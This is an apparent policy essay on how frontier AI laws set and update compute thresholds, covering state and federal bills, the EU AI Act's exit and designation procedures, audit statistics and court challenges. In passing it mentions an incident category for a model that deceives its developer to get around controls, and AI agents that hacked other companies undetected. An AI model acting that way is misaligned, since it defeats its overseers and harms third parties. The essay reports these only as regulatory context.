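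A fixed compute line already catches more models each year, and a fixed capability floor would catch even more, because the compute needed to reach it keeps falling. Nobody could give all of them a 30-day review, so crossing the floor should trigger lighter duties than crossing the relative line, perhaps notice and a standard set of tests. The law also needs a way to remove an ability from the list once open models have it and testing one more model no longer helps defenders prepare. Whoever wants an ability removed should have to show that both conditions are met.

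### How the state laws and federal bills divide the job

New York and Illinois largely followed California. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, finds that the amended RAISE Act closely tracks SB 53 in many respects. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the new version on 27 March 2026. So a legislature can rewrite a definition in three months, at least when it has already struck a deal with the governor. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two.

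| Text | Who reviews the line | Who can change it | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Department of Technology, yearly from January 2027 | Legislature | Line stays |
| New York RAISE Act | State report, first due January 2028 | Legislature | Line stays |
| Illinois SB 315 | State report, first due January 2029 | Legislature | Line stays |
| Great American AI Act draft | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, yearly from January 2028 | Congress | Transparency duties end after three years |
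| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce, at least every two years | Under Secretary, upwards only; otherwise Congress | Line stays |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary may propose a change | Congress, by joint resolution | Line stays |

The states' reviews are staggered, so their thresholds, now all 10^26, may diverge. If California changes its threshold first, developers could face two or three definitions for a year or more. The American Enterprise Institute's report on the three laws, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good argument for light duties, but the threshold that determines who must be transparent is itself a prescriptive rule and also becomes outdated.

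The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the federal Great American AI Act draft largely keeps the states' definitions but adds a revenue test for ordinary frontier developers. The draft's review can only recommend changes. This has a precedent in the U.S. Congress' *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), under which the Commerce Secretary would have sent Congress suggested changes at least every two years.

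Other bills avoid a fixed number. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* would have officials set "capability or other thresholds" entirely by regulation. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), defines frontier models by dangerous capability, so it has no compute figure to go out of date, though somebody still has to decide which capabilities count. If a law leaves every change of threshold to Congress, each change can easily stall. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that in late September Warner asked the Senate to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent, and a single objection from Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request.

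Obernolte and Trahan seem to have reached a similar view between June and July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the 10^26 threshold by regulation, along with the revenue and spending thresholds that identify larger developers. The Under Secretary would have to review all of these at least every two years and publish each decision and the basis for it. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no expiry date.

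The FRONTIER Act sets the best standard of any of these texts. The Under Secretary must set each threshold to cover the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. But the Under Secretary may only raise the thresholds. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, meeting the standard would require much lower thresholds by the first review, two years after enactment, and the Under Secretary could do no more than publish a finding that no increase is warranted.

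One argument for the restriction is that it stops the agency from expanding its own power. Congress may also want to decide for itself whether to regulate more companies, and small developers can plan with more confidence. However, the bill would limit the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders to frontier models and bar states from imposing their own obligations on the same subjects. If a dangerous model fell below the line, Congress would have to pass a new law to bring it under these rules.

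An increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication, the same wait that Congress once imposed on export thresholds. Between one review and the end of the wait after the next review, the largest training runs would have grown 32-fold. The company test would respond faster because it uses revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. Under SB 53, by contrast, a fast-growing developer can avoid the heavier duties until the following January.

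It is unclear whether there would be staff to do the reviews. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill gives the Under Secretary nearly all the work but has no section setting up an office. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for three years and special pay for technical experts. The updating clause, the one meant to keep the others accurate, also refers to lettered subsections of the definitions, which the bill numbers. A committee would normally catch this kind of mistake.

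### A model clause

The clause below combines a relative line with a capability floor. It is drafted on the assumption that the courts accept that much delegation. A separate, lower "testing line" determines which models must undergo the floor's tests, because a test can only catch models that are submitted for it. The agency can raise or lower the testing line.

If the agency publishes no decision, the testing line halves. Even at the slowest plausible rate, improvements in training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 a year, so halving is a cautious estimate of how far the line should fall. It would also give developers just below the line a reason to press the agency for a decision, and the agency a reason to meet its deadline, since missing it would mean more tests. The agency could still publish "no change" without much thought, so the clause requires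 it to answer the main argument against its decision.

1. This law exists to bring two groups of models under review: the most advanced models, because nobody yet knows what they can do, and any model that can give serious help with the harms listed in Schedule 1.
2. A model needs full review if its training compute is at least one tenth of the reference run. The reference run is the largest training run of the developer that ranks second by that measure. Developers report their totals to the agency in confidence, and the agency publishes the resulting line every 1 October.
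3. A model needs notice and standard tests if its training compute exceeds the testing line, which starts at 10^25 FLOP. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research must submit all its new models for these tests.
4. A model that reaches the level in Schedule 2 on those tests stays under review, whatever its training compute and however many other models have reached that level.
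5. By 1 October each year the agency decides whether to raise, lower or keep the testing line, and whether another measure should replace training compute. It publishes its decision, its evidence and its answer to the strongest objection.
6. The agency allows 45 days for public comment before any change. A lower line applies to models released at least 90 days after the final decision. A higher line applies at once.
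7. The agency may remove an ability from Schedule 2 only after publishing evidence that people who would misuse it can already get it elsewhere, and that testing more models for it no longer helps defenders.
8. If the agency publishes no decision by 1 October, the testing line halves on the following 1 January.
9. Every amount of money in this law changes each year in line with national output.
10. The legislature may reverse any decision under this clause by passing a law. If it does nothing, the decision stands.

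## Correcting the trigger case by case

A threshold that is updated every year will still misclassify some models, because training methods improve between reviews and no single number fits every model even on the day it takes effect. Correcting individual cases limits the harm while the threshold is out of date. An exit exempts a harmless model that the threshold catches, and an entry adds a dangerous model that it misses. Among AI laws, the EU's has the most developed procedure for both.

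### Getting out under Article 52

The procedure can start before the model exists. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate its total training compute before it begins pre-training. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must give the figure to two significant digits and explain how the developer estimated it. The Commission tolerates an error of up to 30%. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

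A developer that thinks the threshold wrongly covers its model has to argue so in the same notification. It can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The developer carries the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should supply test scores, or forecast scores if training is not finished. It can also concede that the model is highly capable and argue that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it regards them as part of the duties that follow from classification.

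The two-week limit makes it harder for a developer to show that its model is weak, because the best evidence is a test of the finished model and the deadline may fall months before anyone can run one. The developer may get a second chance, since the Commission must send it a draft decision, give it access to the file and hear its reply before rejecting its arguments.

The Commission gives reasons for its final decision. If it accepts the developer's arguments, the extra duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision, although the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If it rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, and making the arguments does not suspend them.

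The European Commission's text of Article 52 also allows a developer to request reassessment after six months, but only for a model that the Commission designated individually. A developer has no such right if its model crossed the compute threshold and the Commission rejected its argument against classification. These developers need the right more, because the compute threshold is the trigger that ages. Suppose such a model is among the best in the world in 2026 and far behind by 2029. Falling behind does not release it, because the Commission compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification. The Commission might agree to reassess the model, but Article 52 does not require it to.

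No company is publicly known to have won or lost an argument of this kind, although the European Commission has had the power to decide such arguments since August 2025. By the Commission's own account of the first year, its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. The Office began using its formal powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent its first requests for information, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). Article 52 requires a public list of such models, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the Commission has accepted a company's argument without announcing it.

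### What makes an exit usable

Before 2009, few places had left coverage through the Voting Rights Act's bailout procedure, partly because the rules kept most of them from applying. Releases rose sharply once the Supreme Court widened the procedure, so a small number of exits can be weak evidence that few places should be released.

The EU's exit is much cheaper to use. A county had to sue in Washington at its own expense. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a developer submits its arguments through an online system. Developers may still see little to gain, because most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's code of practice and already carry out risk assessments for their other models. A company would also have to argue in a formal document that its new model is not among the best, which is awkward if it is about to advertise the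 opposite.

It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer for facts about its own model, because the developer has the test results and training records. But the legal question is how the model compares with the most advanced ones, and the Commission knows more about those than any single company does. The Commission could publish the leading models' scores on a standard set of tests, so that the developer would only have to show where its own model falls.

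The most serious defect is that Article 52 sets no deadline for the European Commission's decision. The Commission's 2026 procedural regulation doesn't fill the gap, since its stated scope is model evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. If a company sells a model for 12 months and the decision takes eight, a company that argues successfully avoids only four months of duties. With a decision in 60 days, it would avoid ten.

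Preclearance had a better rule, which let a voting change take effect if the Attorney General did not respond within 60 days. An AI law could use a weaker version that pauses the most expensive duties after 60 days until the agency decides. Lifting all duties by default would be risky, because dangerous models would escape them if an understaffed agency fell behind.

The Commission promises to give its reasons to the developer concerned. It could also publish a version without trade secrets, so that the next applicant knows which evidence worked. A developer that loses can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. It has about two months to file, and its duties continue during the case unless the court suspends them. For a model with a short commercial life, the appeal therefore matters mostly as a precedent.

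### Bringing in a model below the line

The Act provides for models that the threshold misses. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes individual designation as a complement to the threshold, for a model with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those the threshold captures. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel can issue one when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

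The decision rests on an overall assessment of seven criteria. Prighter, a compliance firm, reproduces the list in *Annex XIII*: the number of weights, the quality or size of the data set, the training compute (or its cost, duration or energy use), the kinds of input and output, test results, reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The Act presumes a high market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The test results include how independently a model works and which tools it can use, and the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that these can be decisive.

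Three of the seven criteria measure the scale of training, so they share the weakness of the compute threshold. A small model that performs like a large one will score low on all three, and the case for designating it has to rest on test results and user numbers. The Commission can amend the criteria by delegated act without changing the threshold.

A developer whose model falls below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission, so the Commission depends on the panel, its own staff and tips to notice the model. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

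After the Commission designates a model, its developer can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the designation decision". If the designation was wrong from the start, the developer has to challenge it in court instead. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people the right to be heard before any individual decision that would harm them, so the developer should at least be heard before the designation.

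Bail-in under the Voting Rights Act required a proven violation of the Constitution, and the judge decided how long it lasted. Designating an AI model requires only features that suggest a risk, not a violation or harm. That is probably the right choice for AI, because waiting for proof could mean waiting for an attack on a power grid. But predictions are harder to check. If a designated model causes no trouble, it may have been harmless, or the duties may have worked. The low objection rates in the voting cases were ambiguous in the same way.

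Designation therefore needs another limit, and the judge's fixed period is a good model. If a designation lapsed after a year unless the Commission renewed it with fresh test results, officials would have to look at the evidence again without waiting for the company to produce something new. Bail-in's strict standard could also be applied to developers. If a court or regulator found that a company had concealed a serious incident, all its models could be brought under review for a few years on the basis of its conduct rather than a forecast.

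### Contesting a secret standard

These procedures assume that the developer knows the standard. Under the US order of June 2026, the NSA keeps both the hacking tasks and the threshold secret, so a developer can dispute only other points. It can argue that officials tested the wrong version of the model or gave it the wrong tools. It can also dispute whether the model is closed-source and "state-of-the-art", which people briefed on the framework have described as conditions. Because the scheme is voluntary, the developer can also decline to take part.

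The developer cannot show that a task was faulty, that a refusal was wrongly scored as a failure, that the threshold is too low, or that a rival with a similar score got a different decision, because only the government has the information needed to show any of these.

British courts and tribunals have handled a similar problem in national security cases by using special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person affected. An AI version would need a cleared engineer as well as a lawyer, with authority to rerun the test and check the scoring. The developer would learn only whether the result held up. This is much less than a normal appeal offers, but it would catch technical errors, which are the most likely kind.

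### Two models under the EU rules

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that only transcribes speech. That is twice the EU's threshold, but the threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines give a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP as an example of one that is too narrow to qualify. The larger model should be outside the rules too, so its developer would have nothing to notify and would not need an exemption.

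But the developer takes a risk by making that judgement alone. If the Commission later finds that the model is general, it can designate the model, treat the duties as having applied since the model crossed the threshold, and fine the company for not notifying. The law firm Quinn Emanuel expects disputes and lawsuits over how general a model has to be. A cautious company would contact the AI Office first.

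A model trained on a broad range of text that can write essays and computer code is a general-purpose model, even if the company sells it only as a tax adviser. The company must notify, but it then has a fairly strong argument that the model is not among the most advanced. One of the largest models of 2026 took an estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, about 65 times as much as this one, and under the guidelines "most advanced" does not mean a fixed level of capability.

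Article 52 describes the exit as being for exceptional cases, but many other models could use the same argument. If the largest models use about 130 times the threshold amount of compute, most models just over the threshold are probably not among the most advanced. Granting them exits would have the same effect as setting a new threshold, one application at a time.

Suppose a distilled model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs close to the frontier. It counts as a general-purpose model because it generates text and used more than 10^23 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the developer must count the compute used to generate private training data, including discarded samples, but not the compute used to train the large parent model. The total therefore stays at a tenth of the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

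If the same company made both the parent model and the small one, and the parent already has systemic risk, the small model may come under the same duties. The Commission treats a company's later work on a model, after the large pre-training run, as part of the same model, and mentions distillation as a reason for this broad view. It is less clear whether this applies when the small model had a large pre-training run of its own. If a different company trained the small model on the parent's outputs, it would be a separate model.

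If that second company's model really matches the most advanced ones, it has systemic risk under Article 51 whatever its compute, because compute only creates a presumption. The company would owe the full duties from that moment. But the Commission has not yet adopted any benchmark for deciding whether a model matches, and only the compute line and the rule on modified models trigger a duty to notify. So the company could be breaking the law without anyone, including itself, being sure of it. If the model falls slightly short of the most advanced ones, the law covers it only if the Commission designates it.

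| | Transcription model, 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Another company's distilled model, 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model? | No, if it can do only that | Yes |
| Above the compute line? | Yes, but the line does not apply | No |
| Duty to notify? | No | No |
| Who has to act to correct a mistake? | The developer | The Commission |
| When do the extra duties start? | Never, unless the model proves general | When it matches the best models, or when the Commission designates it |

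The rules allow the right answer for both models, but only the first developer has a reason to request it. The distilled model's developer benefits from the mistake, so a system that relied on developers' requests would correct over-inclusion but not under-inclusion.

### Favouritism and arbitrary decisions

Critics can fairly say that case-by-case decisions favor companies with lawyers, evaluation teams and contacts at the agency, and leave room for arbitrary treatment. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 went to about 20 government-approved customers under an unpublished standard. The EU's written procedure is much better, but its central term, "frontier", is loosely defined. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) points out that the term's meaning still depends partly on developers' own criteria, and proposes a public taxonomy of the choices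 behind their safety claims, such as when to stop testing. Two companies with equally strong models could submit different tests and get different decisions. A company that wants to get out of review also has little reason to try hard to bring out its model's abilities. Standard tests run by the agency would reduce both problems.

The usual reply is that a fixed threshold makes more mistakes as it ages. Suppose a threshold catches 30 models in its first year, three of them wrongly. An agency that examined each model and erred once in ten cases would also get three wrong, so individual decisions would cost more without improving accuracy. Suppose that some years later the threshold catches 165 models, the median forecast for the end of 2028, and 100 of them are harmless. If every developer applied for individual review and the agency still erred once in ten cases, it would misclassify about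 17 models instead of 100.

But not every developer will apply. If only the large firms do, and they own 40 of the 100 harmless models, the agency would exempt 36 and leave 64 under duties they should not have, 60 of them from smaller firms. There would be fewer errors in total, but most of those remaining would affect the companies least able to bear them. So the reply is right about accuracy but does not resolve the complaint about fairness.

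Deciding for whole classes of models would solve more of the problem than deciding case by case. The European Commission has done this in competition law. From 1962, companies that wanted an exemption for an agreement restricting competition had to notify the Commission, which received tens of thousands of notifications within a few years. It responded by exempting whole categories of agreement by regulation, and the notification system ended in 2004. Similarly, once the AI Office had accepted the same argument from three or four developers, it could exempt every model with similar compute and test scores, including those whose developers had not hired a lawyer.

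## Checking each year whether the trigger still works

Exits and designations correct only the mistakes that somebody notices. To learn how many go unnoticed, an agency has to examine models on both sides of the threshold on a regular schedule. California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions need not include this. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the Department must assess recent evidence, but the statute does not require anyone to test a model. The Department could therefore comply without finding out whether models below 10^26 FLOP are dangerous.

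Five people could run a fuller audit, with three testing models, one collecting records and one handling the statistics and legal work. The timetable below fits the model clause above, which sets a 45-day comment period and a decision on 1 October.

1. In January, publish how many models the trigger should catch and which results would lead to which decision. Draw a random sample of models below the line.
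2. From February to June, test the sample and a group of models just above the line. Collect review results and incident reports.
3. In July, calculate the indicators.
4. By mid-August, publish the figures with a proposed decision, and invite comments.

### The five indicators

| Indicator | Data needed | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Models and developers caught, against the number intended | Developers' compute totals; a list of notable releases | The count leaves the intended range |
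| Hit rate | The result of every review and what changed because of it | A fall that lasts two years |
| Serious incidents involving models below the line | Incident reports that state the model's training compute | Any such incident |
| Tested capability just above and just below the line | The same tests on both groups | Compute no longer predicts scores |
| Age of the data behind the line | The date of every figure used to set it | Any figure more than a year old |

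An agency can judge whether a trigger catches too many models only if someone has first written down how many it should catch. A law aimed at the most advanced systems might intend to catch 10 to 20 a year, far fewer than a fixed threshold is forecast to catch. Counting is also hard because, as Ansari points out, regulators cannot confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

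Comparing the models above the compute line with a second list based on test scores gives a rough check on the trigger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems at most a year behind the best on broad benchmarks. Suppose 24 models exceed the compute line, 20 meet the performance definition, and 14 do both. The trigger then covers ten models that are not near the frontier and misses six that are. The agency should test those six first. A model with one dangerous skill and poor general scores could be missing from both lists, a weakness that Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their definition.

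A review should count as a hit only if it led the developer to change the model, its safeguards or its release plans. Otherwise reviewers can raise the hit rate by recording trivial findings. The rate also varies a lot by chance when there are few reviews. If a quarter of all models have a problem, an agency that reviews 12 a year will find three on average, but in about one year in six it will find one or none.

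The agency could test ten models trained with up to three times the threshold compute and ten trained with less than the threshold but at least a third of it. Both groups should get the same tests, tools and effort. Ability rises gradually with compute, so the groups will rarely differ much, and a small gap does not prove that the threshold has failed. The agency also has to count how many models in each group reach the level the law treats as dangerous. If hardly any do in either group, the threshold is probably too low. If most do in both, it is too high. If both groups contain some dangerous models and compute doesn't help to predict which ones, it has stopped working as a proxy for danger.

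The age of the data is the easiest indicator to check. The agency keeps a register of every figure used to choose the threshold, with its date. For the 10^26 threshold, the register would be nearly empty, because the 2023 executive order included no reason for the number.

### What a falling hit rate can mean

Suppose an agency finds problems in eight of the 40 models it reviews in its first year, and in two of 40 three years later. Developers may have learned to build safer models, or the trigger may now catch models that were never dangerous. In either case, most of the reviews are wasted effort. But developers may instead be fixing their models beforehand because they expect a review, and the problems would return if the reviews stopped. The 5% hit rate doesn't show which explanation is right. The Supreme Court divided over the Justice Department's falling objection rate in *Shelby County*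 for the same reason.

Three checks can help to separate the explanations.

| Check | If the risk has gone | If review is deterring it |
|---|---|---|
| Test a random sample below the line | Few problems | More problems than among reviewed models |
| Compare drafts with released versions | Drafts are as clean as releases | Drafts fail and releases pass |
| Release some developers from review | Nothing changes | Problems increase |

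The sample below the line helps show whether review deters problems, because the developers of those models don't face review. If 15% of their models have problems and only 5% of reviewed models do, review is probably having an effect, since reviewed models are generally more capable and would otherwise be expected to have more problems. But large developers would have bigger safety teams even without review, which could also explain the difference. Looking separately at the small models that large developers make would show how much that matters. The sample can also show whether the hit rate is falling because dangerous models have moved below the line.

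**Comparing drafts with releases** gives more direct evidence. Suppose nine of 40 drafts fail the tests but only two of the released versions do. Developers fixed seven problems before release, and a hit rate based only on the final versions would miss all seven. The rule has to say in advance which draft counts, such as the first version the developer tests after the main training run, or companies will submit a late, cleaned-up one. Even then, a developer may have fixed a problem for reasons unrelated to the review. The agency should also retest the released version a few months later, because Brundage and colleagues found that companies often update their systems without having outside assessors check them again.

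**Releasing some developers from review** comes closest to an experiment. When preclearance ended in 2013, it ended everywhere at once, and the covered places had not been chosen at random. An agency with legal authority to do so could take 20 developers with clean records, choose ten by lot, and exempt them from full review for a year while still requiring them to give notice. It would then test one new model from each of the 20 after release, without warning. If four of the ten exempt developers' models had problems and only one of the other ten did, that would suggest that review deters problems. But a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would occur about 15% of the time even if review made no difference, so the agency should repeat the experiment before relying on it. It should also exclude any developer whose models have already come close to the dangerous level.

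### How many models to test

If an agency tests 20 randomly chosen models below the trigger threshold and finds no problem in any of them, the threshold may still be missing dangerous models. Even if 10% of the models below it were dangerous, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about 12% of the time.

To find the highest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, statisticians look for the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

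(1 − p)^20 = 0.05

If tests of 20 models below the line find none dangerous, the share of dangerous models below the line could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of models tested, gives nearly the same limit, 15%. If 200 models fell below the line that year, 25 or more of them could still be dangerous.

| Models tested, none with a problem | True rate could still be about |
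|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Sixty models is a reasonable target for a small agency. Automated tests might take two working days per model, or 24 weeks for all 60. Examining the ten highest scorers more closely, at two weeks each, would add 20 weeks, for a total of 44. Three testers could finish that between February and June, with time left for the models just above the line. Automated tests miss some dangerous models, for instance when a capable model refuses the task. If they catch 80% of dangerous models, finding none among the 60 supports a limit of about 6% instead of 5%. If one of the 60 does turn out to be dangerous, the 5% limit rises to about 8%.

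A sample of a given size is more informative when the group is small. If only 60 models are below the line, a clean sample of 20 means that probably no more than six of the 60 (10%) are dangerous. The agency can shrink the group by leaving out models that are years behind the best. It should not pool three years of 20 tests each, because pooling is valid only if the true rate of dangerous models stays the same, which is unlikely in AI.

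The calculation also assumes that the agency picks the models it tests at random. The six models found through the performance list deserve testing, but their results can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest, so they belong in a separate column. The agency can download open-weight models and buy ordinary access to most of the others, which would also let it include Chinese models. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release.

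### What regulators can find out in 2026

**Incident reports** have the widest legal backing. California requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and from January 2027 New York and Illinois will require a report within 72 hours. But under California's rule, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving models that are not frontier models, so the reports that would best show what the trigger misses are voluntary. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal described in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page on the law from Cal OES, the state's emergency office.

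The definition of an incident is narrow too. A California State Assembly analysis lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or alters a model's weights, death or injury after a loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone or deceiving its developer would probably not count. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, describes agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months, and asks officials to consider a definition that would cover such cases. In November, the Governor of California announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but the legislature has not yet acted on them.

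California exempts the incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Each report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. If reports also gave the model's training compute, the state could count incidents above and below the compute threshold. New York may be able to require this without new legislation, because its supervising office can impose further reporting requirements by regulation, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

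Reported incidents also understate harm in general. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2024 with an estimate of about $500 billion a year worldwide, and treats the FBI's figure as a lower bound. The two figures cover different places and kinds of cost, so their ratio isn't a reporting rate. An agency should likewise treat a year's count of reported incidents below the line as a minimum, even when that count is zero.

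Government testing produces better data, but little of it is public. Brundage and colleagues single out the UK's AI Security Institute, which has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, for publishing a relatively large amount about its methods and findings. The American testing centre has far fewer resources. Tests under the US framework of August 2026 are secret, and the framework reportedly covers only state-of-the-art closed models, so even an official with clearance would learn nothing from the tests about models below the trigger's threshold.

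Illinois will require third-party audits under its AI safety law starting in 2028. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that developers must publish a redacted copy of each report within 30 days of receiving it. The audits cover compliance with the law, so they will not show whether it applies to the right models. The law also lets the state charge large developers for the cost of administering it. A similar fee could pay for the yearly sample.

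California has two new laws on AI auditors but does not require developers to hire one. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a voluntary scheme for state-approved verifiers, with criteria due by May 2027, and a compulsory register of AI auditors from 2029. The governor's November recommendations would require independent testing at every stage of a model's development.

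Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that evaluators have conflicts of interest because they work on behalf of the companies whose systems they check. Brundage and colleagues add that an evaluator who wants access to the next model has reason to avoid embarrassing findings. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. These evaluators choose what to assess partly by expected risk, which is sensible, but it means their results can't be treated as a random sample.

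**System cards**, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safeguards, are the easiest evidence to get. New York will accept one as a transparency report and allows redactions for trade secrets and security. Cards often leave out how the tests worked, and sometimes the names of outside testers. Companies' danger thresholds also differ. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's cyber threshold depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's February 2026 framework had no cyber threshold.

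Thresholds also change between versions. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, quotes one developer's threshold that first covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, and later covered only one that "has been used" that way. Another developer disclosed that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk results. An agency should therefore save dated copies of every framework. It also needs scores from tests it has chosen itself for the comparison around the line, since system cards cannot supply those scores.

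### Deciding in advance what the results will mean

The agency should publish a table like this one in January, before it tests anything, because officials who have seen the results can justify whatever they already wanted to do. The numbers are for a random sample of 60 models below the line.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Three or more sampled models reach the dangerous level, most of them just below the line | Lower the line |
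| Three or more reach it, spread widely below the line, or compute no longer predicts scores | Change the measure |
| For two years, hardly any drafts just above the line reach the level, and the sample is clean | Raise the line |
| The hit rate falls, but drafts still fail or exempt developers do worse | Keep the line and the reviews |
| For three years, drafts, the sample and exempt developers are all clean | End full review in stages |
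| The agency tested fewer than 60 models, or developers withheld data | Do not raise the line or end review |

Requiring three dangerous models in a sample of 60 before the agency acts is a compromise. If 1% of the models below the line are dangerous, the sample will contain three or more in only about 2% of years, so the agency will seldom act on a fluke. If 10% are dangerous, the agency will act in about 95% of years. If 5% are dangerous, it will act in only 58% of years, so a legislature that finds 5% intolerable would have to pay for a larger sample or have the agency act on fewer cases.

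If a model below the threshold is involved in a serious incident, the agency should test similar models at once. One incident isn't enough reason to change the threshold, because the cause may have been poor safeguards at one company. If the number of models that trigger review stays outside the intended range for two years, that is enough reason to change the threshold under a law meant to follow the most advanced systems, but under a law meant to mark a level of danger it shows only that the agency needs more staff.

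This approach requires two years of evidence to raise the threshold and one year to lower it, on the view that missing a dangerous model is worse than reviewing a harmless one. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how much of each error they will accept. A legislature that worries more about the burden on companies could reverse the two periods if it does so before seeing the results.

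Ending the regime needs the most care because the agency would stop receiving the draft versions and review results that justified the decision. It could end full review first and keep the notice duty and the yearly sample for another three years, now drawing the sample from models above and below the old threshold. If three or more of the 60 sampled models reached the dangerous level, full review would resume.

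## Defending the trigger in court

A developer that cannot get its model out of review may sue to have the whole trigger struck down. *Shelby County* will help it less than the parallels suggest, because the Supreme Court was protecting states from unequal treatment by Congress, and a company has no "equal sovereignty". To regulate business, Congress also doesn't need the kind of record it compiled for the Voting Rights Act. States might raise equal sovereignty if a federal AI law overrode the laws of a few named states and left similar laws elsewhere in force.

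Other doctrines let a challenger argue that the facts behind a rule are out of date, and judges take that argument far more seriously under some doctrines than others. Suppose that in 2027 Congress bars the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until an agency approves it, and never updates the threshold. By 2030, more than 200 models exceed it, as Epoch AI has projected. A developer whose model is just over the threshold sues, with test results showing that the model is harmless. A distilled model that is skilled at hacking falls below the threshold and needs no approval.

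### A number written into a statute

If the number is in the statute itself and the case involves no special right such as free speech, a developer who challenges it will almost certainly lose. Judges ask only whether the law is a rational way to pursue a legitimate aim. The leading case, *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), concerned a federal law under which a cable operator serving several buildings could need a local franchise if the buildings had different owners, but not if they had the same owner. The justices upheld the distinction without dissent, relying on reasons that Congress might have had. Such reasons can rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data", and the challenger has to rule out every conceivable one.

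In the 2030 case, a government lawyer could argue that larger training runs are more likely to produce abilities nobody expected, or that Congress wanted a simple rule first and a better one later. Either reason would be enough to uphold the trigger, even if no member of Congress had thought of it. The developer also could not win by pointing to the distilled model, because lawmakers are allowed to deal with a problem one part at a time.

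The developer can cite older cases. In 1919 Congress created a commission to control rents in Washington, D.C., where the First World War had caused a housing shortage. The owners of the Chastleton apartment building challenged a 1922 order that cut their rents, arguing that the emergency had ended. In *Chastleton Corporation v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a law depending on an emergency may stop operating "if the emergency ceases or the facts change". The Court sent the case back for a lower court to determine what conditions had been in 1922.

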